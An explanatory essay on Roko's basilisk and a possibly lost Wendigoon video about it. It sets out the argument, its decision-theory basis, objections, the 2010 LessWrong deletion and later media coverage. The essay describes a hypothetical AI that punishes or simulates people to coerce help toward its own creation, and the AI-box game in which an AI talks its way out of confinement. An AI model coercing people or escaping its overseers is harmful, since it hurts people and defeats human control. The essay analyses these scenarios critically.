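# Wendigoon's YouTube Video on Roko's Basilisk

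## Wendigoon, his channel and the video

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. The prospect of punishment would give people who foresaw it an incentive to build the AI quickly. A user named Roko posted the argument in 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The basilisk of folklore is a reptile whose gaze kills. If Roko's argument is right, hearing it is similarly dangerous, because the AI would have a reason to punish only those who had heard of it. That would make the argument an information hazard, meaning information whose spread can cause harm. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the forum for several years under a general policy against spreading such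 hazards, according to LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's Basilisk*.

### From ten views to a million

Wendigoon, whose first name is Isaiah, is an American YouTuber from eastern Tennessee who talks at length about horror stories, conspiracy theories and internet mysteries. The channel name joins "goon" to the wendigo, a spirit of Algonquin legend that inhabits cannibals and appeared in his grandfather's stories. In a 2022 Tubefilter interview, *Wendigoon’s YouTube career is the tip of an iceberg*, he described leaving a pre-medical biology degree after three years because the channel had taken off. The dozen or so videos he made at the start, between September and November 2020, got 10 or 20 views each in their first days. On 20 November 2020 he posted *The Conspiracy Theory Iceberg*, which he remembers as his first video to pass 1,000 views. He kept making iceberg videos, and an 80-minute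 one about disturbing films, posted in February 2021, reached a million views within a week.

Other accounts put the breakthrough earlier. *Why you need to watch Wendigoon*, an article in the student newspaper The Lamron, credits a video on the web horror series Local 58 with a jump from 25,000 views to more than a million "seemingly overnight". That video dates from October 2020, and Know Your Meme's *Wendigoon (YouTuber)* (2023) calls it his first viral one. Such a jump in 2020 is inconsistent with his own recollection. Most likely the Local 58 video got its views later, after the film iceberg had brought people to the channel. If so, almost anything he posted before the middle of February 2021 reached a small audience at first and a large one later.

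By the time of the interview, Wendigoon's videos were drawing more than 15 million views a month, with new ones averaging between 800,000 and just over a million each, and the channel was gaining well over 100,000 subscribers a month. CreatorDB's statistics page *Wendigoon* listed 4.75 million subscribers on 30 November 2026, though growth had slowed to about 10,000 a month.

Wendigoon became popular through iceberg videos, a format that affects how an idea like the basilisk reaches people. An iceberg is a chart that circulates online, with the best-known items on a subject at the top and more obscure ones at each level below. In an iceberg video, the presenter works down the chart and explains the entries. Wendigoon told Tubefilter that the lower entries might be more obscure or more gruesome, depending on the chart. His film iceberg opens with *The Conjuring* and *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre*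 and ends with snuff films. He said the charts were a great way for a beginner on YouTube to cover a lot of information at once.

Iceberg charts do not sort their entries by whether they are true. In *Megalist* (2021), a blogger who writes as Vertigo22 worked through 500 conspiracy theories from two such charts. The entries include the butterfly effect, which is part of chaos theory, and the Project for the New American Century, a real think tank listed a few places after slave colonies on Mars. Vertigo22 suspects that chart-makers invented some entries to tease people who would look for them, and could find nothing about one of the entries. Inclusion on a chart is therefore neither an endorsement nor a warning, and any sorting by truth has to come from the presenter. The basilisk would suit a place low on such a chart because it is obscure, sounds dangerous, and was once banned as a topic.

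### How he worked in 2021

By 2022 Wendigoon was making roughly three videos a month, most of them about an hour long. Each took about a week, with three or four days of research, a day of filming and a few days of editing. He said he had done everything himself until the last couple of videos, when a friend began helping with the editing. He told Tubefilter that he had made his old videos "when I wasn't as keen on how to do research" or on how to frame a narrative, and that he thought his storytelling had improved since.

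The 2022 routine is not a reliable guide to how Wendigoon worked in 2021. TheTVDB, a volunteer-maintained database of television and web series, lists 57 uploads to his channel for that year, nearly five a month. Nine appeared between 5 January and 11 February, one every four or five days. Unless he was preparing several at once, he cannot have spent a week on each, and he is unlikely to have spent three days researching some of them. This doesn't prove an error in any particular video, but it does mean that an account of the basilisk from early 2021 would have come from one person working fast, in a period whose research he later rated as weaker.

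His later productions look different, at least on his second channel, Wendigang. The credits for a 2025 video there on the ghosts of Henry VIII's wives list separate people for research, writing, production and editing, according to TheTVDB's *Wendigang* (2025).

Know Your Meme calls Wendigoon's manner soothing, CreatorDB notes a calm, measured Southern delivery at odds with the unsettling subjects, and the reviewer in The Lamron watches him for comfort and claims to have seen everything at least five times. Know Your Meme also records a complaint from less friendly viewers that his videos are mostly "plot summary". One critic described a five-hour video on the novel *Blood Meridian* as a man reading the book into a camera. Plot summary would be a more serious weakness for an argument like Roko's than for a novel, because a viewer can follow the story of a forum post and its deletion without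 learning why the reasoning might or might not hold.

### Which video?

Wendigoon's video on Roko's basilisk supposedly dates from about 2021, but none of the 57 titles TheTVDB lists for that year mentions Roko or a basilisk. No transcript, review or reliable description of the video has been found either. Its exact title, upload date, length, view count, published description, structure, tone, verdict on the argument and any warning to viewers are therefore unknown, and it may never have existed as a separate upload.

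The candidate with the closest title is *The Game that can Destroy the World: AI in a Box*, a 24-minute video uploaded on 11 February 2021, a week before the film iceberg. It appears to be about a role-playing experiment for which Yudkowsky wrote a protocol. According to RationalWiki's article *AI-box experiment*, one person plays a superintelligent AI that wants to be let out of confinement, and another plays the "Gatekeeper", who can release it. The two then talk. The original rules allow two hours, but the game ends sooner if the Gatekeeper gives in or everyone gets bored. The person playing the AI may not offer the Gatekeeper real-world incentives.

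The basilisk could plausibly come up in a video about this game, because Yudkowsky is central to both stories and in both a machine gets its way without physical force. However, the boxed AI talks with its jailer and can try one approach after another, while the basilisk never communicates with anyone and its threat depends entirely on people working out in advance what it would do. Explaining the AI box therefore does not explain Roko's argument, and the title alone is not enough to establish whether Wendigoon mentioned the basilisk in the video.

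The other serious possibility is that the video is an instalment of his conspiracy theory series. In 2021 alone, the series had 14 instalments totalling almost seven and a half hours, from the second half of part five in January to a "season finale" on Christmas Day. Vertigo22 links the chart that Wendigoon used and says that he had already covered much of what was in *Megalist*. If the basilisk is on that chart, an instalment probably covers it, and someone could easily remember that passage later as a separate video. The chart would give only the name, so a reader would need the recording to find out how long he spent on it and whether he thought it was nonsense.

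The video's accuracy should be judged differently depending on which of the two candidates it is. A 24-minute video has time to explain the argument and an objection or two. An iceberg entry shares its instalment with many others and may get only a couple of minutes, in which case the omission of the decision theory would be due more to the format than to a poor explanation.

Two other uploads from 2021 could have been misremembered as a basilisk video. *A Hopeful Hell: I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream*, from November, is about Harlan Ellison's short story, in which a computer keeps the last humans alive in order to torture them. *The SCP Iceberg Explained*, from January, has the word "COGNITOHAZARD" in its title. In SCP, a collaborative horror-writing project, a cognitohazard is something that harms whoever perceives it. A video from another year, or from the second channel, would not appear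 among the 57. TheTVDB files Wendigang videos with the specials, which had reached number 107 by November 2025.

If people have a single upload in mind, the AI-box video is the best guess, but it is only a guess.

### "Now that you know"

Other programmes on the basilisk are easier to identify, and their published descriptions show what a mass audience usually hears about it first. The idea had appeared in horror lists well before Wendigoon started. A meme encyclopedia's entry on *Roko's Basilisk* traces this to "10 Scariest Theories Known to Man", a video released by the YouTube channel Countdown Central in December 2015.

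The podcast Haunted Talks (2022), which normally covers the paranormal, released an episode on the basilisk in February 2022. Its description includes a warning to listeners, followed by an invitation to anyone who loves "a good metaphysical mystery that challenges our perceptions" and wants a good chill. The warning is part of the invitation, since someone who has chosen a podcast about hauntings is unlikely to leave because the next story might be frightening.

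Kyle Hill, a science YouTuber, took the opposite line in September 2022. The title of his 13-minute video, *How to Defeat Roko's Basilisk*, promises a solution. The description in TheTVDB's *How to Defeat Roko's Basilisk* (2022) calls the basilisk "a chilling existential threat", but immediately qualifies this with "if you take it seriously" and a question about whether anyone should. The quotation marks around "most dangerous thought experiment" also distance the description from that claim. Hill still relies on the fear, since defeating the basilisk only matters if it is dangerous, but he offers the audience a piece of reasoning.

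The Why Files, a YouTube series on mysteries, went furthest in March 2026. Its 30-minute episode is subtitled *The Forbidden Thought Experiment*, and the description in TheTVDB's *Roko's Basilisk* (2026) includes nightmares within hours, an immediate deletion, a cult, six people dead and "the idea you can't un-know". The claims about events can be checked against the written record. Among them is a different kind of claim, addressed to the reader: "Now that you know, you're already in its crosshairs."

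That sentence is the standard basilisk hook, and it works because a threat can influence only someone who is aware of it. If the AI punishes people in order to have motivated them, it would achieve nothing by punishing those who had never heard of it, so ignorance is a complete defence until someone hears the idea. With one line, the presenter moves the audience from watching a story to being in it, much as in the films where a videotape kills whoever watches it.

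The line "you're already in its crosshairs" is true only if Roko's argument works. If any step of his reasoning fails, the listener is exactly as safe after hearing it as before. A programme that opens with this hook gives the conclusion before any of the premises, so a viewer who stops there hears only the conclusion. A presenter can avoid this by adding a few words of attribution. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* uses a similar hook in its headline, which describes a banned thought experiment "you might regret reading about". But when it describes the danger of having heard the idea, it adds "according to the thought experiment" in parentheses, which keeps the chill while telling the reader whose claim it is.

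The description of the Why Files episode states the whole idea in one sentence and calls the reader a target in the next. If that were true, reading the description would be enough to cause the harm, even without watching the video. Someone who really believed this would not publish the description, so warnings on basilisk videos are weak evidence that their makers think the idea is dangerous. The same would apply to a warning from Wendigoon, if he gave one.

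## Roko's argument and whether it works

### The post of July 2010

Roko set out the argument on 23 July 2010 in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He had written about this burden the day before, discussing how people who think AI is the world's most important cause can give it everything without feeling guilty about neglecting those they love. According to RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, some donors to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had partners who threatened to leave them over their donations.

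The AI in Roko's argument is benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence's goal should be coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Roko asked how such an AI, if someone built it, would treat people who could have made it arrive sooner.

About 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could save many of them once it exists. An AI that adds up human welfare would therefore count each day of delay as an enormous loss. Donations might shorten the delay, so the AI would want people in its past to have given more. It could not ask them to, but if they could foresee that it would punish anyone who gave too little, they would have a reason to give more. Roko raised the possibility that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than their entire disposable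 income. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and precommitting means binding yourself in advance to do something you would have no reason to do later.

The threat covers few people. Those who had ignored the subject would enjoy the AI's good world, while perhaps the less generous half of existing donors would suffer in it. Roko added that anyone who gave more out of fear would be an even more likely target, presumably because the threat works on such a person. He admitted this would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

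The AI might simulate people to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations for it, even if the original people had been dead for centuries.

Roko also offered donors a cheap way to avoid punishment. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket would win in some branch. A donor who bought a ticket, firmly committed to giving all the winnings to AI research, would have kept their side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

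Roko wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to threaten the people working to reduce existential risk. He was not trying to raise money. When one commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates instead of donations, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He argued that if someone builds an AI on CEV, it may punish its own supporters. A reader who accepts that has at least as much reason to oppose the AI as to fund it.

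### Influence without time travel

The link between a future AI and a present donor comes from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A very accurate predictor offers someone two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the predictor has already put $1 million inside if it expected the person to take only that box, or nothing if it expected them to take both.

Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, people should judge an act by what it causes. Since the money is already in place, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque one contains. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. Taking only the opaque box yields more on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

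Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking one box. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of every copy or accurate prediction of its reasoning. Yesterday's prediction and today's choice come from the same reasoning, so a person who reasons their way to taking one box will find that the predictor has filled it. The predictor filled the box because it foresaw the choice, so this requires no backward causation.

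In the basilisk, the person exists before the AI and has to predict it. Suppose Alice can read the complete program of Bob, an AI that will start running after her death. If the program contains a rule to harm whatever Alice cares about unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to pay before Bob exists. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will see no point in punishing a past decision, and Alice can read that in the program too. If he follows timeless decision theory, he could reason that Alice's prediction of him and his own decision come from the same rule, so being the kind of agent that punishes gets him paid. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works without communication and only because the victim predicts the threatener. Stuart Armstrong had introduced the term on LessWrong four months before Roko's post.

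Roko was building on timeless decision theory, which was unfinished. Yudkowsky's paper on the theory ran to about 120 pages, but he put off formally stating the algorithm.

### When would punishing pay?

A policy of punishment is worthwhile only if the good done by the extra help it causes outweighs the suffering it inflicts and the resources it uses. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the 150,000 daily deaths. Suppose 1,000 people understand the stakes, and each would give $1,000 to an AI project if the AI had no policy of punishing. Because they foresee the policy, they give $3,000 each on average, an extra $2 million in total. Every $1 million brings the AI forward by one day, which saves 150,000 lives. The AI punishes the 500 least generous people, and counts the suffering and resources used as equal to losing 100 lives per person punished.

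| Response to the policy | Extra giving | Lives gained | Cost in lives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People foresee it and give more | $2 million | 300,000 | 50,000 | +250,000 |
| People give the same whatever the AI's policy is | $0 | 0 | 50,000 | −50,000 |
| People foresee it and halve their giving in protest | −$0.5 million | −75,000 | 50,000 | −125,000 |

If people's giving does not depend on the AI's policy, punishment brings in no extra help, however much they give or however valuable each day is. Someone might give $3,000 in terror after watching a video about the basilisk. If they would have been just as terrified of an AI that never punishes anyone, the AI gets the money either way, and punishing them only adds a cost. On these numbers, punishing is worthwhile only if more than a sixth of the extra $2 million depends on what the AI will really do.

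### Objections and replies

Most people's first objection is that once the AI exists, everyone has already donated or failed to, so punishing them gains it nothing. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle in a 2014 Reddit comment, but he also gave the best reply. The same reasoning implies that two rational players must always betray each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate but each does better still by betraying the other. Many theorists reject that result and have looked for theories on which an agent keeps a promise after the benefit has passed. Such an agent may also be able to carry out a threat after it has nothing left to gain. This reply shows only that punishment could be rational for some agent. But Yudkowsky put the probability that an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection would torture its supporters at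 about zero.

A bigger problem is that people cannot verify the threat. Alice could read Bob's program, but nobody can read the program of a superintelligence that does not exist yet. RationalWiki compares a human modelling such a mind to an ant modelling a human. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out. Precommitment does not help, because a commitment that donors cannot check affects them no more than a bluff would.

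A defender could answer that detailed knowledge is unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance, and a person could reason in general terms that an AI wanting early help would adopt whatever policy produces it. But the same general reasoning suggests that the AI would prefer to bluff. That reasoning gives the donor no way to tell an AI that will punish from one that won't, so the donor would fear both equally.

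Even a donor who could predict the AI perfectly might refuse to pay. In 2010 Yudkowsky advised accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. Threatening someone is pointless if threats do not change what they give. RationalWiki adds that if the AI's simulation of a person fails to predict the refusal, it is not accurate enough to count as that person.

The best reply is that the AI could commit itself to punishing people who refuse, hoping they will foresee this and give in. Yudkowsky has since answered this kind of threat with a game in which two players divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky's strategy is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns just under $5 on average, slightly less than asking for a fair half. Nobody has proved that a rational agent can always protect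 itself in this way, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2010 that the theory needed for a proof was unfinished. Roko's readers don't need a proof, though, because the threat is already useless against anyone who gives nothing extra, even if it frightens them.

Another difficulty is that other possible AIs could make opposite demands. One example, drawn from Harlan Ellison's story about a computer that torments the last humans, is a machine that hates having been made and punishes the people who helped. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, invented an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man in New York buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Defenders can fairly reply that people are trying to build a benevolent AI and nobody is trying to build Egbert. But they also need a benevolent AI that punishes stingy donors to be more likely than one that punishes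 nobody, or one that discourages blackmail by penalising those who give in to it, and Roko's post doesn't establish this.

The argument also needs many things to be true together. If it depended on ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all ten being true would be less than one in a thousand.

Finally, a copy may not be you. Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in a passage reposted in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), gives the premise behind the threat: a perfect copy of your mind "would essentially be you", so making one amounts to bringing you back to life. *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) rejects this, and the blogger even denies being the same person as their own future self. The threat of punishing copies cannot motivate people who do not care what happens to their copies.

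There are two decent replies to the objection that a copy is not the original person. People can care about a suffering copy without believing that it is them, as they care about their children. And if the AI arrived within a donor's lifetime, it could punish the donor directly. RationalWiki adds that an accurate copy of someone long dead would require an immense amount of information that no longer exists. The objection about copies is therefore strong only for people who die before the AI arrives, whereas the problem of verifying the threat applies to everyone.

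### Pascal's wager

Popular accounts often compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the wager as a choice between believing, which brings eternal bliss if God exists and wastes some hours in church if not, and not believing, which frees up Sunday mornings but risks eternal fire. In both arguments, the punishment is so terrible that people are supposed to act on the possibility now, even if it is unlikely.

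They are also both open to the many gods objection, which is that other religions offer the same rewards and punishments for different beliefs. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, a journal article on the wager, argues that some people can be blameless or even praiseworthy for considering only one religion. It accepts that this defence produces several Pascals, including a Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim one. A similar defence of the basilisk would produce several basilisks, each with its own demands.

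Roko's argument differs from Pascal's wager in the purpose of the punishment and the size of the stakes. Whether Pascal's God and hell exist doesn't depend on how anyone bets. Roko's AI depends on people to build it and punishes only to influence them, so if they reliably ignored the threat, it would have no reason to punish. Pascal could disregard the exact odds because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however improbable the reward is. Roko's punishment is vast but apparently finite, and people must give up all their spare money to avoid it, so the probability matters a great deal.

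### Roko's later views

A few months after the post, Roko put the chance of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500. By 2020 he was himself comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, and RationalWiki reports that he thought the many gods objection defeated both.

Roko returned to the subject in March 2025 in a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. The episode, *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (Shapira, 2025), covers the basilisk for a little under 12 minutes near the end. The title is the host's wording and ends in a question mark, so it is weak evidence that Roko now sees something good in the idea. Shapira's published summary covers only Roko's views on AI risk in general. It says Roko thinks that aligning AI with human values is easy, that the chaos and fighting around building superintelligence could destroy humanity soon, and that going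 without AI is more dangerous still. If he is right about the last point, delay does great harm, as the 2010 argument assumed, but it does not follow that an AI would punish anyone for causing the delay.

### What short retellings get wrong

Roko's point was that the AI people hoped for, not an evil one, might punish those who didn't help create it. IFLScience's short article keeps this detail, describing an AI that has surpassed humanity and still acts in humanity's interests. Anyone who finds Wendigoon's video can check whether it does the same or makes the AI evil, which would be a simpler horror story.

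The AI would carry out its punishment in the future, on people still alive or on copies. People today are influenced by their own prediction of that punishment. This is also easy to garble. TheTVDB's description of the Why Files episode has the AI "look back through time" to punish people, and RationalWiki's opening lines call the punishment retroactive. A viewer who thinks the story involves time travel may reject the argument for a reason that doesn't apply to it.

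Short versions of the argument also tend to exaggerate who is in danger. *Redux*, on The Last Word on Nothing, tells readers that the post has raised their chances of eternal punishment "merely by exposing you to the possibility." Roko's AI would punish only people who knew the stakes and gave too little, and Roko did not say that the punishment would last forever.

The most damaging omission is decision theory. Without it, the AI seems to want revenge, and the audience can't see why anyone took the idea seriously. A presenter can fix this by explaining, in one sentence, that the AI would have a reason to punish only if people had correctly predicted that it would and had donated more as a result.

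## What happened on LessWrong and how the story spread

### The post, the reply and the deletion

Roko was a respected and prolific LessWrong user and an intern at the Singularity Institute when he posted his argument on 23 July 2010. The idea may not have been his. According to RationalWiki, people at the institute were already discussing something like it that month, and Roko mentioned in his post one person there who had worried about it "to the point of having terrible nightmares".

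Yudkowsky replied in the comments on 24 July, according to the reference list of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article by the anthropologist Beth Singler. In the reply, which LessWrong's wiki reprints, he called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capitals, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He wrote that he was banning the post to keep it from giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences a reason to carry out their threats.

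According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all its comments within four hours. He left a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would be reason enough to remove it even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case".

Roko left LessWrong of his own accord and deleted everything he had written there. Yudkowsky did not ban him. Roko returned briefly in December 2010 under a new username and wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". He meant much more than the basilisk, and regretted ever clicking the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology. IFLScience reports that he also came to regret posting the argument.

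The ban on the topic lasted until October 2015, a little over five years. Moderators occasionally went through old threads and left pages full of "comment deleted", while users discussed the basilisk in hints. One protester tried to blackmail the site over the ban. They threatened to email right-wing bloggers whenever they saw a post censored, hoping to get a harmful regulation passed that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky didn't give in, which was consistent with his own advice about threats. By November 2014 the ban had weakened enough that users discussed the basilisk openly in a thread of more than 200 comments.

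### What Yudkowsky believed

The record supports the claims that Yudkowsky thought some version of Roko's argument might be harmful and that he objected to anyone publishing an idea they believed was harmful. Retellings often conflate these with a third claim, that he believed the argument.

He denied the belief in a long explanation on Reddit in August 2014. He wrote that the possibility that Roko was right about an AI built on CEV "never occurred to me for a fraction of a second". He was defending himself four years later, a few weeks after an embarrassing magazine article. Still, his 2010 reply lends the denial some support, because it told people to ignore all acausal blackmail, and he would be unlikely to advise that if he expected the blackmailer to punish them.

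Readers in 2010, though, could easily have thought that Yudkowsky believed Roko's argument. In his reply, he never plainly said that Roko was wrong, and he said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". The deletion notice expressed only a hope that the argument was false. Yudkowsky conceded part of this in 2014, when he listed his errors and included his failure to make clear that yelling at Roko didn't mean agreeing with him.

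He did think some version might be dangerous, and said so in both years. On Reddit he explained that he had deleted the post because he feared "some unknown variant" might be a real hazard. Even then he held back some of his objections to the basilisk, in case a clever reader could exploit a flaw in the ones he gave.

Yudkowsky objected to publishing the idea whether or not the argument worked. Roko thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured for having it, and he put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky saw no benefit to anyone in reading it, so he considered even a small chance of harm reason enough not to publish. He compared the post to the image in "BLIT", the 1988 David Langford story that this sense of "basilisk" comes from. In the story, villains spray a mind-destroying picture on walls, and decent people try to scrub it off.

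Yudkowsky stressed the danger more in his 2010 reply and the bad manners of publishing more in his 2014 explanation. The two are compatible, but someone who has read only the later one will get a calmer picture of him than the forum's users got at the time.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and he called removing the post "a huge mistake". But he continued to defend the general rule that people should not spread ideas that might be information hazards.

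Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated a drawback of the rule. When he deleted the post, he also deleted comments containing many good arguments against it, and later sweeps removed more. A frightened reader could therefore learn that a terrible idea existed, but not why most people thought it was wrong. LessWrong's wiki now quotes a paper on information hazards which advises that the best response is often "no response". Saying nothing or answering Roko calmly would probably have been better than shouting and then deleting the post.

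### Did readers panic?

Some people were distressed, but the evidence for panic is thin.

The best-known case is the person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares. Roko reported the nightmares in the post itself, so they came before it. According to TheTVDB's description of the Why Files episode, people suffered nightmares "within hours" of the post, which gets the order wrong and turns one person into several. IFLScience misattributes Roko's sentence about the nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was quoting it in order to answer him. This makes a second-hand report by an intern look like an admission by the forum's founder.

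Yudkowsky separately reported damage in his deletion notice, but he didn't say how many people were affected, name them or describe the damage. Slate wrote in 2014 that the post had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. YouTuber Carl Brown was still repeating that claim in remarks that West Coast Stat Views reposted in July 2026.

The best evidence of lasting distress comes from RationalWiki, whose editors say they wrote their page on the basilisk because worried LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. They don't say how many. The page has a section for these readers, with arguments against the basilisk and a suggestion that a therapist will know how to treat an anxiety they recognise as unreasonable. RationalWiki is hostile to LessWrong and its editors may like the story for that reason, but they are unlikely to have invented the readers and then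 written several pages to reassure them.

In a 2016 survey, current and former LessWrong users were asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, another 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole community, and even brief, mild unease would count as a yes. The survey is good evidence that the basilisk bothered some people, but it provides little evidence about breakdowns.

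LessWrong users have long complained that outsiders exaggerate how much the basilisk frightened people. Gwern, a well-known member, wrote that only a few users seemed to take it very seriously, and that people who made confident claims about its victims didn't know any. The forum's wiki says that sources describing widespread fear cite only the ban as evidence. That is a fair criticism of Slate, but less fair to RationalWiki, which had the emails. The ban also made evidence hard to collect on either side, because even users who thought the argument was silly couldn't say so on the forum.

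A handful of people badly upset in 2010, and a larger number mildly uneasy later, would fit all of this.

### How outsiders heard of it

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that the forum's leaders had to censor it to protect everyone's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this belief from Yudkowsky's behaviour. Other editors later misread Roko as promoting Yudkowsky's project when he was criticising it. Since LessWrong did not allow discussion of the subject, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years.

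The Why Files is right that the deletion helped to spread the idea, but it spread slowly at first. LessWrong users called the deleted text "the Forbidden Post", and the name "Roko's basilisk" appeared only in February 2011. Google searches for the name did not rise sharply until late 2012, more than two years after the deletion.

Slate brought the basilisk to a much larger audience on 17 July 2014 with David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that the basilisk threatens only people who have committed themselves to timeless decision theory and the other premises, because only they could give in to such a threat. He asserted that at least some LessWrong members did believe all of it, but he was more worried about people who thought they had "transcended conventional morality".

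RationalWiki's criticism is more careful. Its editors accept that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong endorses the basilisk, but point out that they endorse almost all of its premises. This is largely true, and it explains why the argument came from LessWrong. But members could accept those premises without accepting the conclusion, which also needs a threat that donors can verify. Critics can point to at least one prominent believer. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. But most people who commented on LessWrong at the time rejected Roko's argument.

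In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in the hidden caption of a strip about the AI-box experiment. In a LessWrong thread titled *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, some members blamed the site's founder for the attention the basilisk had received. One guessed that a hundred more people had heard of it because of his reaction. Another thought he had no right to complain that people learned about it from RationalWiki after he had censored it on LessWrong for years. A third proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money.

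Yudkowsky kept making things worse. He posted a 12-paragraph comment about RationalWiki on xkcd's Reddit forum, where nobody had mentioned the site. Moderators removed it for breaking their rule about being nice, but later restored an edited version. Earlier that year, he had also expelled people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, including several who had discussed the Slate article. He said he was removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only those who mocked the basilisk.

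The members who say that outsiders made the story famous are right, but the outsiders had a great deal of help. Celebrities then spread it further. In 2018 Elon Musk went to make a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko's basilisk" and found that the musician Grimes had already used it in a 2015 video, as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* recounts.

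The idea that a whole community believes in the basilisk has persisted. Carl Brown's 2026 passage calls it a "belief", and Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) describes it as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". Retellings seldom distinguish between an argument that many people discuss and one that many people think is sound.

### What was there to find in 2021

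Anyone preparing a video in 2021 could have got most of this right from RationalWiki. In March of that year, its article gave the date of the post, quoted the angry reply and the deletion notice, and included Roko's regret and the survey figures. It also quoted Yudkowsky's denial that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it. But a reader who stopped after the introduction would have learned that some LessWrong users took the argument "quite seriously" and missed the denial. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a blog post from August 2020, treated RationalWiki as the definitive source and reasonably left open how seriously the forum had taken the idea.

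LessWrong's wiki gave the members' side and quoted Yudkowsky's explanations at length. Slate's article was livelier and easier to read than either wiki, but it was the least reliable of the three on what LessWrong users believed. Wikipedia had an article on the basilisk until April 2021, when editors debated deleting it and turned it into a redirect. Wendigoon could have used that article if he made his video in February, but not if he made it at Christmas.

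There is no evidence that Wendigoon used any of these, and nobody can compare his version of the history with the record without knowing what he says in the video. If the recording turns up, its mistakes may help identify his sources. For instance, a claim that several users were on the verge of breakdown would suggest that he used Slate or something based on it.

### The Zizians

The Why Files episode ends with a cult that the basilisk "inspired" and six people dead. The group is the Zizians, followers of Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came out of the rationalist community around LessWrong. Shortly after a border agent died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont, Read (2025) described them in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* as a cult implicated in at least six murders since 2022. In *Zizians*, Kay (2026) reviews a book by the journalist Andy Ngo and credits it with showing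 how LaSota turned AI doom and Roko's basilisk into a cult tied to eight deaths. The two figures are not directly comparable because Read counts murders and Kay counts deaths.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with the idea of basilisks. It quoted her blog, where she described coming to believe that she would "be tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs if she went on trying to save the world.

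LaSota feared hostile AIs that would punish her for helping, which is in one respect the opposite of Roko's argument. Her fear is closer to the unknown variants that worried Yudkowsky, and it suggests he was right to think such ideas could cause someone persistent distress.

It is much weaker evidence about the killings. A frightening belief on a leader's blog does not explain why a follower shot anyone, or why a traffic stop turned into a gunfight. Showing that the basilisk played a part would require evidence linking it to a particular killing, such as what the killer wrote or said beforehand. Calling it the inspiration for the whole group also leaves out a broader explanation. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in the same community, pointed to the conviction that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She thought that this alone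 was "a chunk of the way" towards a doomsday cult, and people can hold that conviction without having heard of the basilisk.
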